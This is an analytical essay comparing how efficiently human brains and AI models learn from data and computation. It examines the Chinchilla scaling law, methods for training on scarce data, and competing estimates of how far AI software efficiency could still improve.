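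The best evidence that the algorithm matters is the 500-fold saving in data from DQN to EfficientZero. Similarly, BabyLM's organisers trained GPT-2 and several versions of GPT-BERT on the same 100 million words. GPT-2 averaged 55.4 on the language tasks, while the GPT-BERT versions scored between 57.8 and 63.0. Both results show that algorithms can improve a great deal on fixed data, but they don't show that the brain's algorithm is better still.

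None of the comparisons with people varies only the size of the model. Results on ARC-AGI-3 hint that size matters, since ARC Prize lists a score of only 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Fable, but the two models' training probably differed too. Small systems can also do well when their developers build them for the task. The team Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6%, using a program that anyone can download and run offline.

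## Could model size explain why people need less data?

The brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts leading AI models at roughly 5 × 10^12 parameters. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so people might need less data because their networks are bigger, even if their learning algorithm is no better.

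Byrnes rejects this explanation but agrees that it is coherent, and says it is popular among people who work on language models. He points to differences that size can't explain, such as that people keep learning as they go and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. But these differences don't show how much size contributes. To work that out, we need to know how much less data a model needs when it is larger.

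### The Chinchilla law

The best-known answer comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a larger model that the researchers built to test their findings:

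*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If a model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and *L* is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 14% would have a loss of 2. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, assuming the model sees each one once. The other symbols are constants.

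| Constant | Meaning | 2022 value | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | Scale of the penalty for having too few parameters | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | How fast that penalty shrinks as *N* grows | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | Scale of the penalty for having too little data | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | How fast that penalty shrinks as *D* grows | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

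*E* isn't zero because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a writer will say next.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the 2022 constants. They recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts, then fitted the formula again. The original constants were off because the fitting program had stopped too early. Those constants gave a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones give about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla.

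### How much data can extra parameters save?

Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between parameters and data in the best possible way. Training takes 6*ND* operations, so a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% less data. At the best split, this exchange leaves the loss unchanged, which means that a 1% change in either quantity has the same effect:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

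The penalty for size is therefore β/α times the penalty for data, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The penalty for size disappears, so the penalty for data can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. Because that penalty is proportional to 1/*D*^β, the amount of data can fall by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Infinite parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of 8.5 with the 2022 constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, which supports Patel's statement that the reduction would be "a factor of ~10". Even with the 8.5-fold reduction, a model that trained on 100 trillion tokens would need about 12 trillion, or 60,000 times the 200 million that Patel estimates for a person.

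Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of this result, and two other fits support this. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that α and β are both about 0.353 for a different collection of text, which means unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of 7.1. The constants in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) give a factor of 8.5. If α and β are equal, both would have to be about 0.05 for the factor to reach a million.

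Most of the data saving also comes from the first increases in model size. The table shows how much data larger models would need, according to the corrected law, to match the loss of a compute-optimal model with one billion parameters.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 23 billion | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 10 billion | 6.5 billion | 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP |
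| 100 billion | 4.3 billion | 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 1 trillion | 3.6 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Unlimited | 3.2 billion | Unlimited |

Larger models are more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. According to the scaling law, going from five trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion would cut the data needed to about a quarter but take four to five times as much computation.

The limit of 7 to 8.5 applies only to models that start out compute-optimal. For instance, K2-Horizon's seven-billion-parameter model was trained on far more text than the optimum, and the law implies that a model of unlimited size could match its loss with 115 to 260 times less data. Size therefore explains a good deal when comparing a person with a small model, but much less when comparing a person with one of the largest. A model with five trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens would have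 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the optimum.

These are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the original fit had 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the law to only the smaller 2022 training runs and used it to predict larger ones, up to 50 times beyond the range of the fit. The predictions got worse the further they went beyond that range.

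The law also assumes that a lack of data hurts a large model no more than a small one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the text many times. The lack of data hurt larger models more. If that holds at larger scales, extra parameters would save even less data than the Chinchilla law predicts.

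### Is the brain undertrained?

Davidson and Houlden apply the same law to the brain and reach a very different conclusion. They treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume it receives one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 in all. That is one data point for every 100,000 parameters, whereas the rule of thumb for language models is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a brain would need 2 × 10^15 data points, which would take 63 million years to receive at one per second.

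They therefore call the brain severely "undertrained". They say that if the Chinchilla law applied to the brain, a smaller model trained on more data could match its performance using four to five orders of magnitude less training computation. An appendix gives Besiroglu's more exact figure of 4.5 orders of magnitude. They think undertraining is plausible because animals don't live long enough to gather more experience.

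They don't describe the smaller model, but the law gives its size. Putting *N* = 10^14 and *D* = 10^9 into the formula with the 2022 constants gives:

*L* = 1.69 + 0.007 + 1.12 = 2.82

Almost all the avoidable loss comes from the lack of data. The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has about 350 million parameters and trains on 8 billion tokens. Training it takes 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, compared with 6 × 10^23 for a network the size of a brain. The difference is a factor of 35,000, or 4.5 orders of magnitude, which matches Besiroglu's result. The original paper rounds α and β to 0.34 and 0.28, which lowers the parameter count to about 250 million. The corrected constants give 290 million parameters and 7 billion tokens.

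The arithmetic is right, but a language model with 350 million parameters is far less capable than a person. It can write grammatical sentences, but it can't do research, run a business or learn a trade. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, the law predicts a loss of 1.92, far better than the 2.82 it predicts for the brain. These losses are equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 15% for Chinchilla and 6% for the brain.

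People may be so bad at guessing the next token that a loss of 2.82 is close to theirs, but in that case loss is the wrong measure of what a brain can do. Davidson and Houlden want to know how efficiently AI could match a person at AI research, and a model that matches a person only at guessing words doesn't help answer that.

The brain also lies far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested the law. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, they left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because the formula couldn't fit them. Some large models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar amounts of computation. By Davidson and Houlden's count, the brain's ratio is 40,000 times lower than 0.4.

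Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's best balance between size and data might be completely different from a transformer's, and their estimates of the saving range from 10-fold to 100,000-fold. They may be right that a longer education would make people more capable, but a law fitted to transformers is a weak basis for estimating how much.

Patel applies the scaling law only to AI models, finds that size can't account for human learning, and concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". If he is right, nobody can use the transformer's curve to calculate how undertrained the brain is.

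### Does a second of experience hold more than one token?

One could defend using the law by arguing that Davidson and Houlden counted too little data. By the earlier estimates, a second of sensory input is equivalent to between a few hundred and about three million tokens, depending on how it is counted.

The table shows how the result changes, using the 2022 constants and a network of 10^14 parameters.

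| Data points per second | Cheapest model with the same loss | Its training data | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 million parameters | 8 billion tokens | 35,000-fold |
| 1,000 | 100 billion parameters | 7 trillion tokens | 130-fold |
| 1 million | 17 trillion parameters | 3,000 trillion tokens | 2-fold |

At 1,000 data points per second, the equivalent model is large enough to be a more plausible match for a person, but the brain is then much less undertrained and most of the saving disappears. At a million per second, almost none is left. Defending the law this way makes it more believable for the brain, but requires giving up the conclusion that Davidson and Houlden drew from it.

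Assuming more data points per second also raises the estimate of the brain's computation. At six operations per synapse for every data point, the brain would perform 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s with one data point per second, close to Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15. With 1,000 per second, it would perform 6 × 10^17, above the top of the range he got by counting signals at synapses. The brain could need less computation if each data point involved only a small share of its synapses, which seems likely given how rarely neurons fire. But a network that uses a thousandth of its connections at a time may not follow a scaling law for networks that use all of them.

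Nobody knows how much text a given amount of human experience is equivalent to. The estimated reduction in data ranges from 2-fold to 35,000-fold depending on the conversion rate, so the result mostly reflects which rate is chosen.

### Replacing data with computation

A learner can also get more from each example by spending more computation on it. AI developers have a practical reason to try this, because the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

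The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. According to a summary in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text for the models in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

Qin and colleagues worked out how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one, using models with 14 to 600 million parameters. They replaced *D* in the Chinchilla law with:

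effective data = *D* + η × *D*′

Here *D*′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of each one, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as valuable as a new token). As *D*′ grows, η falls, so the effective data levels off however long training continues. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, their formula gives a ceiling of about five times the original text. For one with seven billion parameters, which is larger than any they trained, the ceiling is about 2.5 times. Less text per parameter raises the ceiling.

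Training repeatedly on the same text eventually makes a model worse because the model starts to memorise it. Kim and colleagues found that developers can delay this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training. In their experiments with 200 million tokens, the best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With this setting, larger models kept getting better, and the trend suggested that a model of unlimited size would match the standard method with 2.29 times less data.

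They did better still by training several models separately and combining their predictions. They estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would need 5.17 times less data. The best combination they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less. Training it took about 10^20 FLOP if each model made 16 passes through the text, as their general rule suggests, compared with about 10^16 for a compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens.

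Kim and colleagues reported a larger saving in mathematics. They trained eight copies of a Llama model with three billion parameters on four billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens got 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, some of the saving came from better training settings that the single model didn't have. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a model trained on four billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

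Another method is to have a model write new text based on the old. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of related documents to produce one from the other, then used it to write a large new collection. A three-billion-parameter model trained on the original and new text together did better than one trained on the original text repeated for the same number of tokens. On question-answering tests, it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement gained from 20 times as much real text.

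Several of these savings are measured against different baselines, so they can't simply be multiplied together.

| Method | Compared with | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Also training on text with random words hidden | Strong weight decay | 1.3-fold |
| 32 rephrasings of each document | Strong weight decay | 1.48-fold |
| 32 explanations inserted into each document | Strong weight decay | 1.8-fold |
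| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | Standard training | 2.29-fold |
| The same, with unlimited models combined | Standard training | 5.17-fold |

The first result is from Xu and colleagues. The next two are from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), which used 200 million tokens of real text. A Llama model trained on about 15 trillion tokens wrote the rephrasings and explanations. Some of the saving may therefore come from knowledge already in the Llama model, though the researchers argue that this isn't the whole explanation.

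*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes a fairer design for when data are scarce. The rewriting model trains on the same limited text as the model it helps, plus only seven million tokens of rewrites from outside, so any improvement has to come almost entirely from the original text.

A learner can also build a model of its surroundings and practise inside it. EfficientZero learned Atari games this way from two hours of play. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without entering the game during training. Programs can also store past experiences and train on them again, which is called replay. The brain seems to do something similar, since patterns of activity from recent experience reappear during rest and sleep in the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

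### Does practice in imagination count?

Byrnes objects to using these methods to explain away the difference between people and AI. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Suppose it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 39,999,900 internally. Byrnes says he would find that interesting but would still care about all 40 million games, because they are an important part of how the program learned.

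He also points out that a person who replays a memory or plays chess in their head mostly stops paying attention to their surroundings, so the imagined practice replaces real experience and adds little to the total. He accepts that repeated passes and imagined play are valuable when data are scarce, but he considers them largely irrelevant to a comparison with people.

Whether he is right depends on the question. If a robotics company can collect only 100 hours of real driving, a program that learns from those hours by imagining a million more has solved the company's problem, and it is sample-efficient in the usual sense. But if people become good drivers after a small number of hours, real and imagined combined, the program still hasn't matched the way they learn. In the earlier accounting, imagined practice lowers *D* and raises *k*, the number of operations per item.

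Someone in the same discussion suggested that people might run many simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible. Sleep alone probably couldn't supply enough simulations. If the brain replayed experience at normal speed through eight hours of sleep, it would add only half as much practice as 16 waking hours. At 20 times normal speed, it would add ten times as much as the waking hours. That would be a large benefit, but far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of imagined games for every real one in Byrnes's example.

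### Does AI have the better learning rule?

Geoffrey Hinton has used the brain's size to argue that AI may have the better learning rule. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* mentions that he once thought backpropagation was less efficient than whatever the brain does, but came to believe it might be much more efficient. Backpropagation is the standard way of working backwards from a network's error to adjust each parameter.

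His reason is that a large language model knows far more facts than any one person but stores them in far fewer connections (a twentieth as many, by Patel's figures). If so, backpropagation may be better than the brain's learning rule at packing information into connections.

This argument is about the number of parameters, while Patel's is about the number of samples, so both could be right. AI could be better at storing a huge amount of data in a limited network, while the brain could be better at learning from limited data with a huge network. Each system may suit its circumstances, since developers can buy more text more easily than a person can extend their life.

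But knowledge per connection is weak evidence about the learning rule, because the model sees far more data per connection than the brain does. A compute-optimal model trains on 20 tokens for each parameter. A person who takes in 200 million tokens gets two millionths of a token for each synapse, one ten-millionth as many. We would therefore expect the model to hold more facts per connection even if both used the same learning rule.

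A fair test would give both learning rules the same number of connections and the same data. Nobody can run this test yet, because the brain's rule isn't understood well enough to run on a computer. Researchers also haven't trained a transformer with anything like the brain's ratio of connections to data. Kim and colleagues' experiments with scarce text used at most seven parameters per token, while a person has about 500,000 synapses for each token they hear or read.

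## Which comparisons bear on how far AI software can still improve?

The undertraining calculation is one part of a larger estimate by Davidson and Houlden, who conclude that AI software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI can do AI research. Their estimate starts from the brain, and most comparisons between brains and AI can't support an estimate of this kind. To tell us how much better software could do on existing chips, a comparison has to meet five conditions:

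1. Both systems reach the same capability. Otherwise the cheaper one may simply do less.
2. Both costs come from the same stage, so training is set against training or running against running.
3. The cost is in operations, because energy also depends on the hardware.
4. The comparison accounts for each system's priors and data, so that nobody mistakes a head start for a better way of learning.
5. The cheaper method would run on available chips and keep its advantage there.

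### Have AI systems matched people?

The condition of equal capability is especially hard to meet. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

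Earlier that month, Anthropic published its models' scores on the Remote Labor Index in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5.2, set to high effort, scored 41.3%. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

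AI, with some guidance from a mathematician, has proved a theorem that no one had managed to prove in 167 years, but it still falls short of professionals on most freelance projects. An average of the two results would depend on how much weight we gave each. The freelance index doesn't measure overall ability on its own, since one freelancer wouldn't always match another's work.

Davidson and Houlden avoid some of this difficulty by considering only one job, AI research. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from their publisher, the research group Forethought, proposes a test for that job. Under this test, AI reaches parity when an AI company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.

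Forethought expects AI that matches human researchers' output to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than they are, but worse at learning new skills from little data and at applying them in new situations. It might fall below parity again after inventing new methods. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, and no such material will exist for a method that AI has just invented. Two systems could therefore do equally good research while differing greatly in how well they learn, which is what the comparison is supposed to measure.

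### Which conditions the comparisons meet

The table applies the five conditions to some of the comparisons made so far.

| Comparison | Same capability | Same stage | Counts operations | Accounts for priors and data | Cheaper method runs on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's data centre and a brain's 20 watts | No | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Llama's training energy and a brain's energy over 30 years | No | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
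| Words that a person and a leading model take in | No | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| A leading training run (10^26 FLOP) and a brain over 30 years (10^24 FLOP) | No | Yes | Roughly | No | Unknown |
| GLM and software developers on the same tasks | Partly | Yes | Roughly | No | Yes |
| EfficientZero and DQN on Atari games | Roughly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| K2-Horizon's sparse and dense models | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

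Only the last comparison comes close to meeting all five. K2-Horizon's sparse model did about as well as the dense one after training on the same number of tokens, with about a seventh as many operations. That is a software improvement of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. But comparisons between AI models measure only improvements that developers have already made, so they can't show how much further software could improve.

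The brain is useful here because it is an existing learner that nobody has copied. The comparison of 10^26 with 10^24 FLOP is the most relevant one in the table, but to indicate how far AI software can still improve, it would need to be made at the same capability and account for what people inherit. We would also need some reason to think the brain's method would work on chips.

### What an existence proof shows

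If a person can learn to do AI research with 10^24 operations, then a method that needs only 10^24 operations exists. That gives a minimum for software headroom, as long as developers could move the method to chips:

minimum headroom = AI's training operations ÷ (brain's operations × conversion factor)

The conversion factor is the number of operations a chip needs to do the work of one brain operation. If an AI system takes 10^28 FLOP to reach the same ability and the conversion factor is 1, software could improve at least 10,000-fold.

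The factor could be much higher, because GPUs are inefficient at the brain's kind of sparse computation. Cannell suggests in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the brain's 10^14 synaptic operations per second might be equivalent to 10^16 FLOP/s on a GPU, a factor of 100. That would lower the minimum from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, and a factor of 10,000 would remove it. The factor could also be less than 1 if programmers found a more direct way to compute what the neurons compute.

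The comparison also assumes that developers can give AI the brain's priors. Evolution designed the newborn brain, and the 10^24 operations don't include that design work. If developers can't supply an equivalent design, their system will have to learn some of what people inherit, and the minimum room for software improvement will be smaller.

Even a well-supported minimum would only show what is possible. Someone would still have to discover the method, and the existence of a working brain doesn't indicate how long that will take.

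The brain also sets no upper limit on how efficient AI software can become. It shows that its own level of efficiency is possible, but software may exceed that level. For the computation needed to run a model, the brain may not even provide a useful lower bound on the improvement still possible, because by the earlier estimate GLM already used about 75 times fewer operations on a task than a software developer's brain. There could still be large savings to find, but this comparison provides no evidence of them.

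### From a future AI researcher to human learning

Davidson and Houlden apply this argument to a future AI system that could replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume it would take 10^28 FLOP to train, about a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the biggest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. For a person's learning they use the central estimate of 10^24 FLOP over 30 years:

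10^28 ÷ 10^24 = 10^4, or four orders of magnitude

They meet the condition of equal capability by assuming that each operation is as useful for AI research in the AI system as in an expert's brain. If the company trains and runs its AI at 10^21 FLOP/s, it can run the equivalent of a million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. That is 1,000 brains' worth of thinking for each of the 1,000 human researchers to be replaced, close to the 30 × 30 = 900 in the definition.

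The arithmetic is consistent, but nobody has measured the 10^28 FLOP figure. If training such an AI took only 10^27 FLOP, the gap would be three orders of magnitude instead of four. The more compute today's methods would need to train an AI researcher, the larger the estimated headroom. Davidson and Houlden call this a "very toy calculation" and widen the result to between two and six orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty about both the AI and the brain.

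### Seven factors beyond human learning

They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible learning, and list seven ways to improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Type | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the network | Data | 10 | 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | Data | 3 | 10 |
| Better material | Data | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | Algorithm | 3 | 100 |
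| Combining the advantages of the most able people | Algorithm | 3 | 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | Algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | Coordination | 3 | 10 |
| **All seven multiplied** | | **7 × 10^3** | **9 × 10^13** |

The range for the amount of data comes from treating the brain as undertrained. The factor for relevance is based on an expert in machine learning spending at most eight hours a day on focused learning, while an AI system could learn for 24. That gives a factor of three, and counting the hours the expert has spent on poetry and history could raise it to ten. The factor for better material reflects how much faster people learn from an outstanding teacher, and the possibility that AI could produce demonstrations better than any person's.

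The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and an inability to use one set of weights in many places. Each synapse also adjusts using only nearby information, while backpropagation can carry an error signal through an entire network. Davidson and Houlden note two disadvantages for AI. Chips have their own constraints, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory, and AI developers can't develop hardware and algorithms together if the chips are fixed, as evolution could with the brain.

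The estimate for human differences rests on the assumption that combining the best genetic variants, and making more changes of the same kind, could raise a person's IQ by more than 100 points. By a rough calculation, 30 points are equivalent to doubling the computation, so 100 points would be equivalent to increasing it about tenfold. The case for a better learning algorithm is that evolution often leaves poor designs in place, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it began. Copies of an AI system could coordinate better by exchanging their internal numbers directly instead of communicating in words.

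Together the seven factors add up to about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of this range "seems extremely high" and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to reach human learning gives their total of 6 to 16.

Some rows may count the same improvement twice. If a tenth of what a person learns from is relevant, replacing the rest with relevant material would give the brain ten times as much useful data. This would also make the brain less undertrained, so the same change appears in two rows. Genetic differences between people may also work by improving the learning algorithm, which has its own row.

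The extremes are also unlikely, because all seven factors would have to be at the same end of their ranges. If the factors were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of results would lie between 6.5 and 11.3. This calculation does not adjust for double counting.

### How much depends on data?

Grouping the factors shows where most of the supposed headroom comes from.

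| Factors included | Orders of magnitude beyond human learning |
|---|---|
| Data | 2 to 8.5 |
| Algorithm and coordination | 2 to 5.5 |
| All seven, before the reduction for double counting | 4 to 14 |
| All except undertraining | 3 to 9 |

Undertraining contributes one to five orders of magnitude, more than any other factor, but has the weakest support because the estimate applies a scaling law for transformers to the brain. Without it, the total including the gap up to human learning falls from 6–20 to 5–15 orders of magnitude, before any reduction for double counting. The remaining factors are mostly guesses too, and their lower ends together come to only about 700-fold.

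Coordination differs from the other gains because better communication between copies may help them achieve more as a group without reducing the number of operations needed to train each one. It therefore belongs in an estimate of how much more useful AI could become, rather than of how few operations it could learn with.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that, with the same training computation, AI could become more capable by an amount that would otherwise require 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more computation. This assumes that capabilities would keep growing with computation as they have in recent years, far beyond the scales at which anyone has trained a model. They don't expect the computation needed for training to fall by 16 orders of magnitude, because they think this kind of saving would reach hard limits much sooner. Cutting a training run of 10^28 FLOP by that much would leave 10^12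 FLOP, a hundredth of what a chatbot uses for an ordinary reply.

### Doubts about the estimate

The paper calls its figure for the limits of software a "massive remaining uncertainty" and admits that the figure involves a fair amount of guesswork. One reason it gives for scepticism is that the gains would be much larger than any seen so far. The biggest it cites is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. On the other hand, it says that some factors, such as the physical constraints, could be larger than its upper estimates. It also warns that less capable AI systems may make many of the easy improvements before an AI researcher arrives, leaving less headroom afterwards.

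Past progress gives a sense of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a total gain of 6,930-fold, or 3.8 orders of magnitude. Three more estimates appear in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that Byrnes revised in February 2026. They suggest that the computation needed for a given result has halved every six to eight months, which is about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would take 12 to 32 years. (Davidson and Houlden describe the same distance as 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because they include the growth in computation.)

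These rates may not continue. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that most software progress might be due to better data, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If better data accounts for most of the progress, future progress depends on whether data can keep improving.

Forethought thinks AI software can keep improving, but that the improvement will become harder. Companies now raise the quality of their data by paying experts to record demonstrations, or by having AI reproduce complex software that people have written. Both methods rely on skills people already have, so once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each problem for a long time. Forethought concludes that earlier forecasts, including its author's own, may have been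 too aggressive, although it expects progress to slow rather than stop.

Counting the computation used to produce training examples affects the range of 3 to 300 for better material. An AI system that thinks for a long time to produce each example uses computation that a count of the next model's training operations may leave out. Suppose better examples reduce a training run from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP, but producing them takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The training run then needs 100 times less computation, but the total for the whole project falls only by about half.

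Many improvements help more in larger training runs, so growing computation may also have made past software progress look faster than it would have been on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against predicting future progress from the past. In its later article on data, Forethought says progress might be half as fast if companies couldn't increase their training computation. Software would then approach its limits more slowly, but those limits could be just as far away.

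### Could one gaming GPU be enough?

Byrnes expects a way of training AI that needs far less computation. He guesses that something like one consumer gaming GPU could run an AI system as capable and as fast as a person, and could also train it from random parameters. He puts the training at a thousandth of the computation that language models were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

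Byrnes's example of a gaming GPU, which performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would need more than seven years for this. He expects researchers to use more powerful equipment in practice, such as ten H100s, which would finish in a little over three weeks at their peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s each.

His main reason is his low estimate of the brain's computation, at most 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, 20 years comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations. He thinks programmers who understood the brain's method could carry it out with much less computation than imitating neurons would take. He also believes that most of the cortex runs a single learning algorithm, simple enough for the genome to describe, and that AI researchers haven't found it yet. Sample efficiency matters less to his argument, though he thinks the brain is much better than today's AI at learning from limited data.

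If Byrnes is right, human-level AI needs 5.7 orders of magnitude less compute than the 10^28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume. He also sees a lot of room for improvement beyond that, since an artificial brain could have more neurons, run faster and combine what its copies had learned.

The estimate depends on an algorithm that nobody has demonstrated. A commenter on his 2025 forecast calculated that running 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the computation of a human lifetime, cost about $200,000. Many research groups can afford experiments on that scale, so someone is more likely to find the method soon if it exists, but it is also a little more surprising that nobody has found it yet. A single GPU might also have too little memory, unless the brain's knowledge fits in a few gigabytes.

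### Would better learning take more computation?

The mid-2026 *LessWrong* post that Byrnes answered predicts nearly the opposite. It attributes most of the apparent data gap to unfair comparisons and argues that the known ways of closing the rest, such as imagined practice and replay, usually take more computation.

Some of the experiments on scarce data support this. The combined models that Kim and colleagues trained saved data but used about 10,000 times as much computation as a compute-optimal run on the same text.

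The post acknowledges that some methods save both data and computation, such as the preparation with cellular automata that Lee and colleagues tested. It predicts that developers will use up the easy gains of this kind, and that further data savings will then require more computation. It concludes that training human-level AI is probably at least three orders of magnitude beyond the best consumer GPU, though a finished model might run on one.

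It also gives reasons to doubt that the brain's learning rule would work better than backpropagation on chips. Theories of how the brain adjusts its synapses have to rely on local, noisy signals. Many of the resulting methods run the network several times before each adjustment or need extra networks, and so far they haven't matched backpropagation on large models. Adam, the standard method for turning backpropagation's results into parameter changes, is still widely used after more than a decade of attempts to replace it, although newer methods have brought some real gains.

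This is good evidence about the methods researchers have tried, but it can't rule out the kind of discovery Byrnes has in mind. A method can also use more computation on each example and still use less in total. If it needed a thousandth of the data and did 100 times as many operations on each example, it would cut the total computation tenfold.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

Cannell thinks AI software is unlikely to suddenly improve by many orders of magnitude because evolution has already searched widely for good designs. Distant branches of the animal kingdom arrived at similar solutions, and AI researchers later arrived at neural networks. He argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a much better method would have to be very hard to find and work well on chips that manufacturers increasingly design for neural networks.

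He compares this to video games. Programmers soon learned to get the most out of each new console, but even the best programmers could not make a modern game engine run on a 1970s Atari. Software for a given machine has limits, and engineers can sometimes reach them within a few years.

But evolution and AI research may have found similar answers because they faced similar restrictions. Animals compute with slow cells that can't complete thousands of steps one after another in the time it takes to recognise a face, so brains couldn't evolve to use an algorithm that requires this, although a chip could run one. Cannell replies that chips also get most of their power from doing many operations at once, and that a strictly serial program wastes nearly all of a GPU's circuits. This is a strong argument against purely serial programs, but an AI system could combine mostly parallel computation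 with some long chains of steps.

Neural networks began as an imitation of the brain, so AI researchers didn't search for algorithms independently of it. They have also favoured methods that suit the available hardware. The similarity between brains and AI is therefore weaker evidence of a limit on software improvement than it would be if two unrelated searches had reached the same result.

Cannell's work on the brain's energy use doesn't settle how far AI software can still improve. If neurons are within a factor of ten of the physical limit on energy efficiency, the brain's hardware has little room to improve, but an algorithm that needs a thousandth as many operations could still exist.

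Cannell estimates that training human-level AI on GPUs would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Even that is less compute than the training run Davidson and Houlden imagine, and the difference would leave considerable room for software to improve.

| Source | Training computation for human-level AI | Room below 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | About 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.7 orders of magnitude |
| Davidson and Houlden, if AI learned as efficiently as people | 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP | 2 to 6 |
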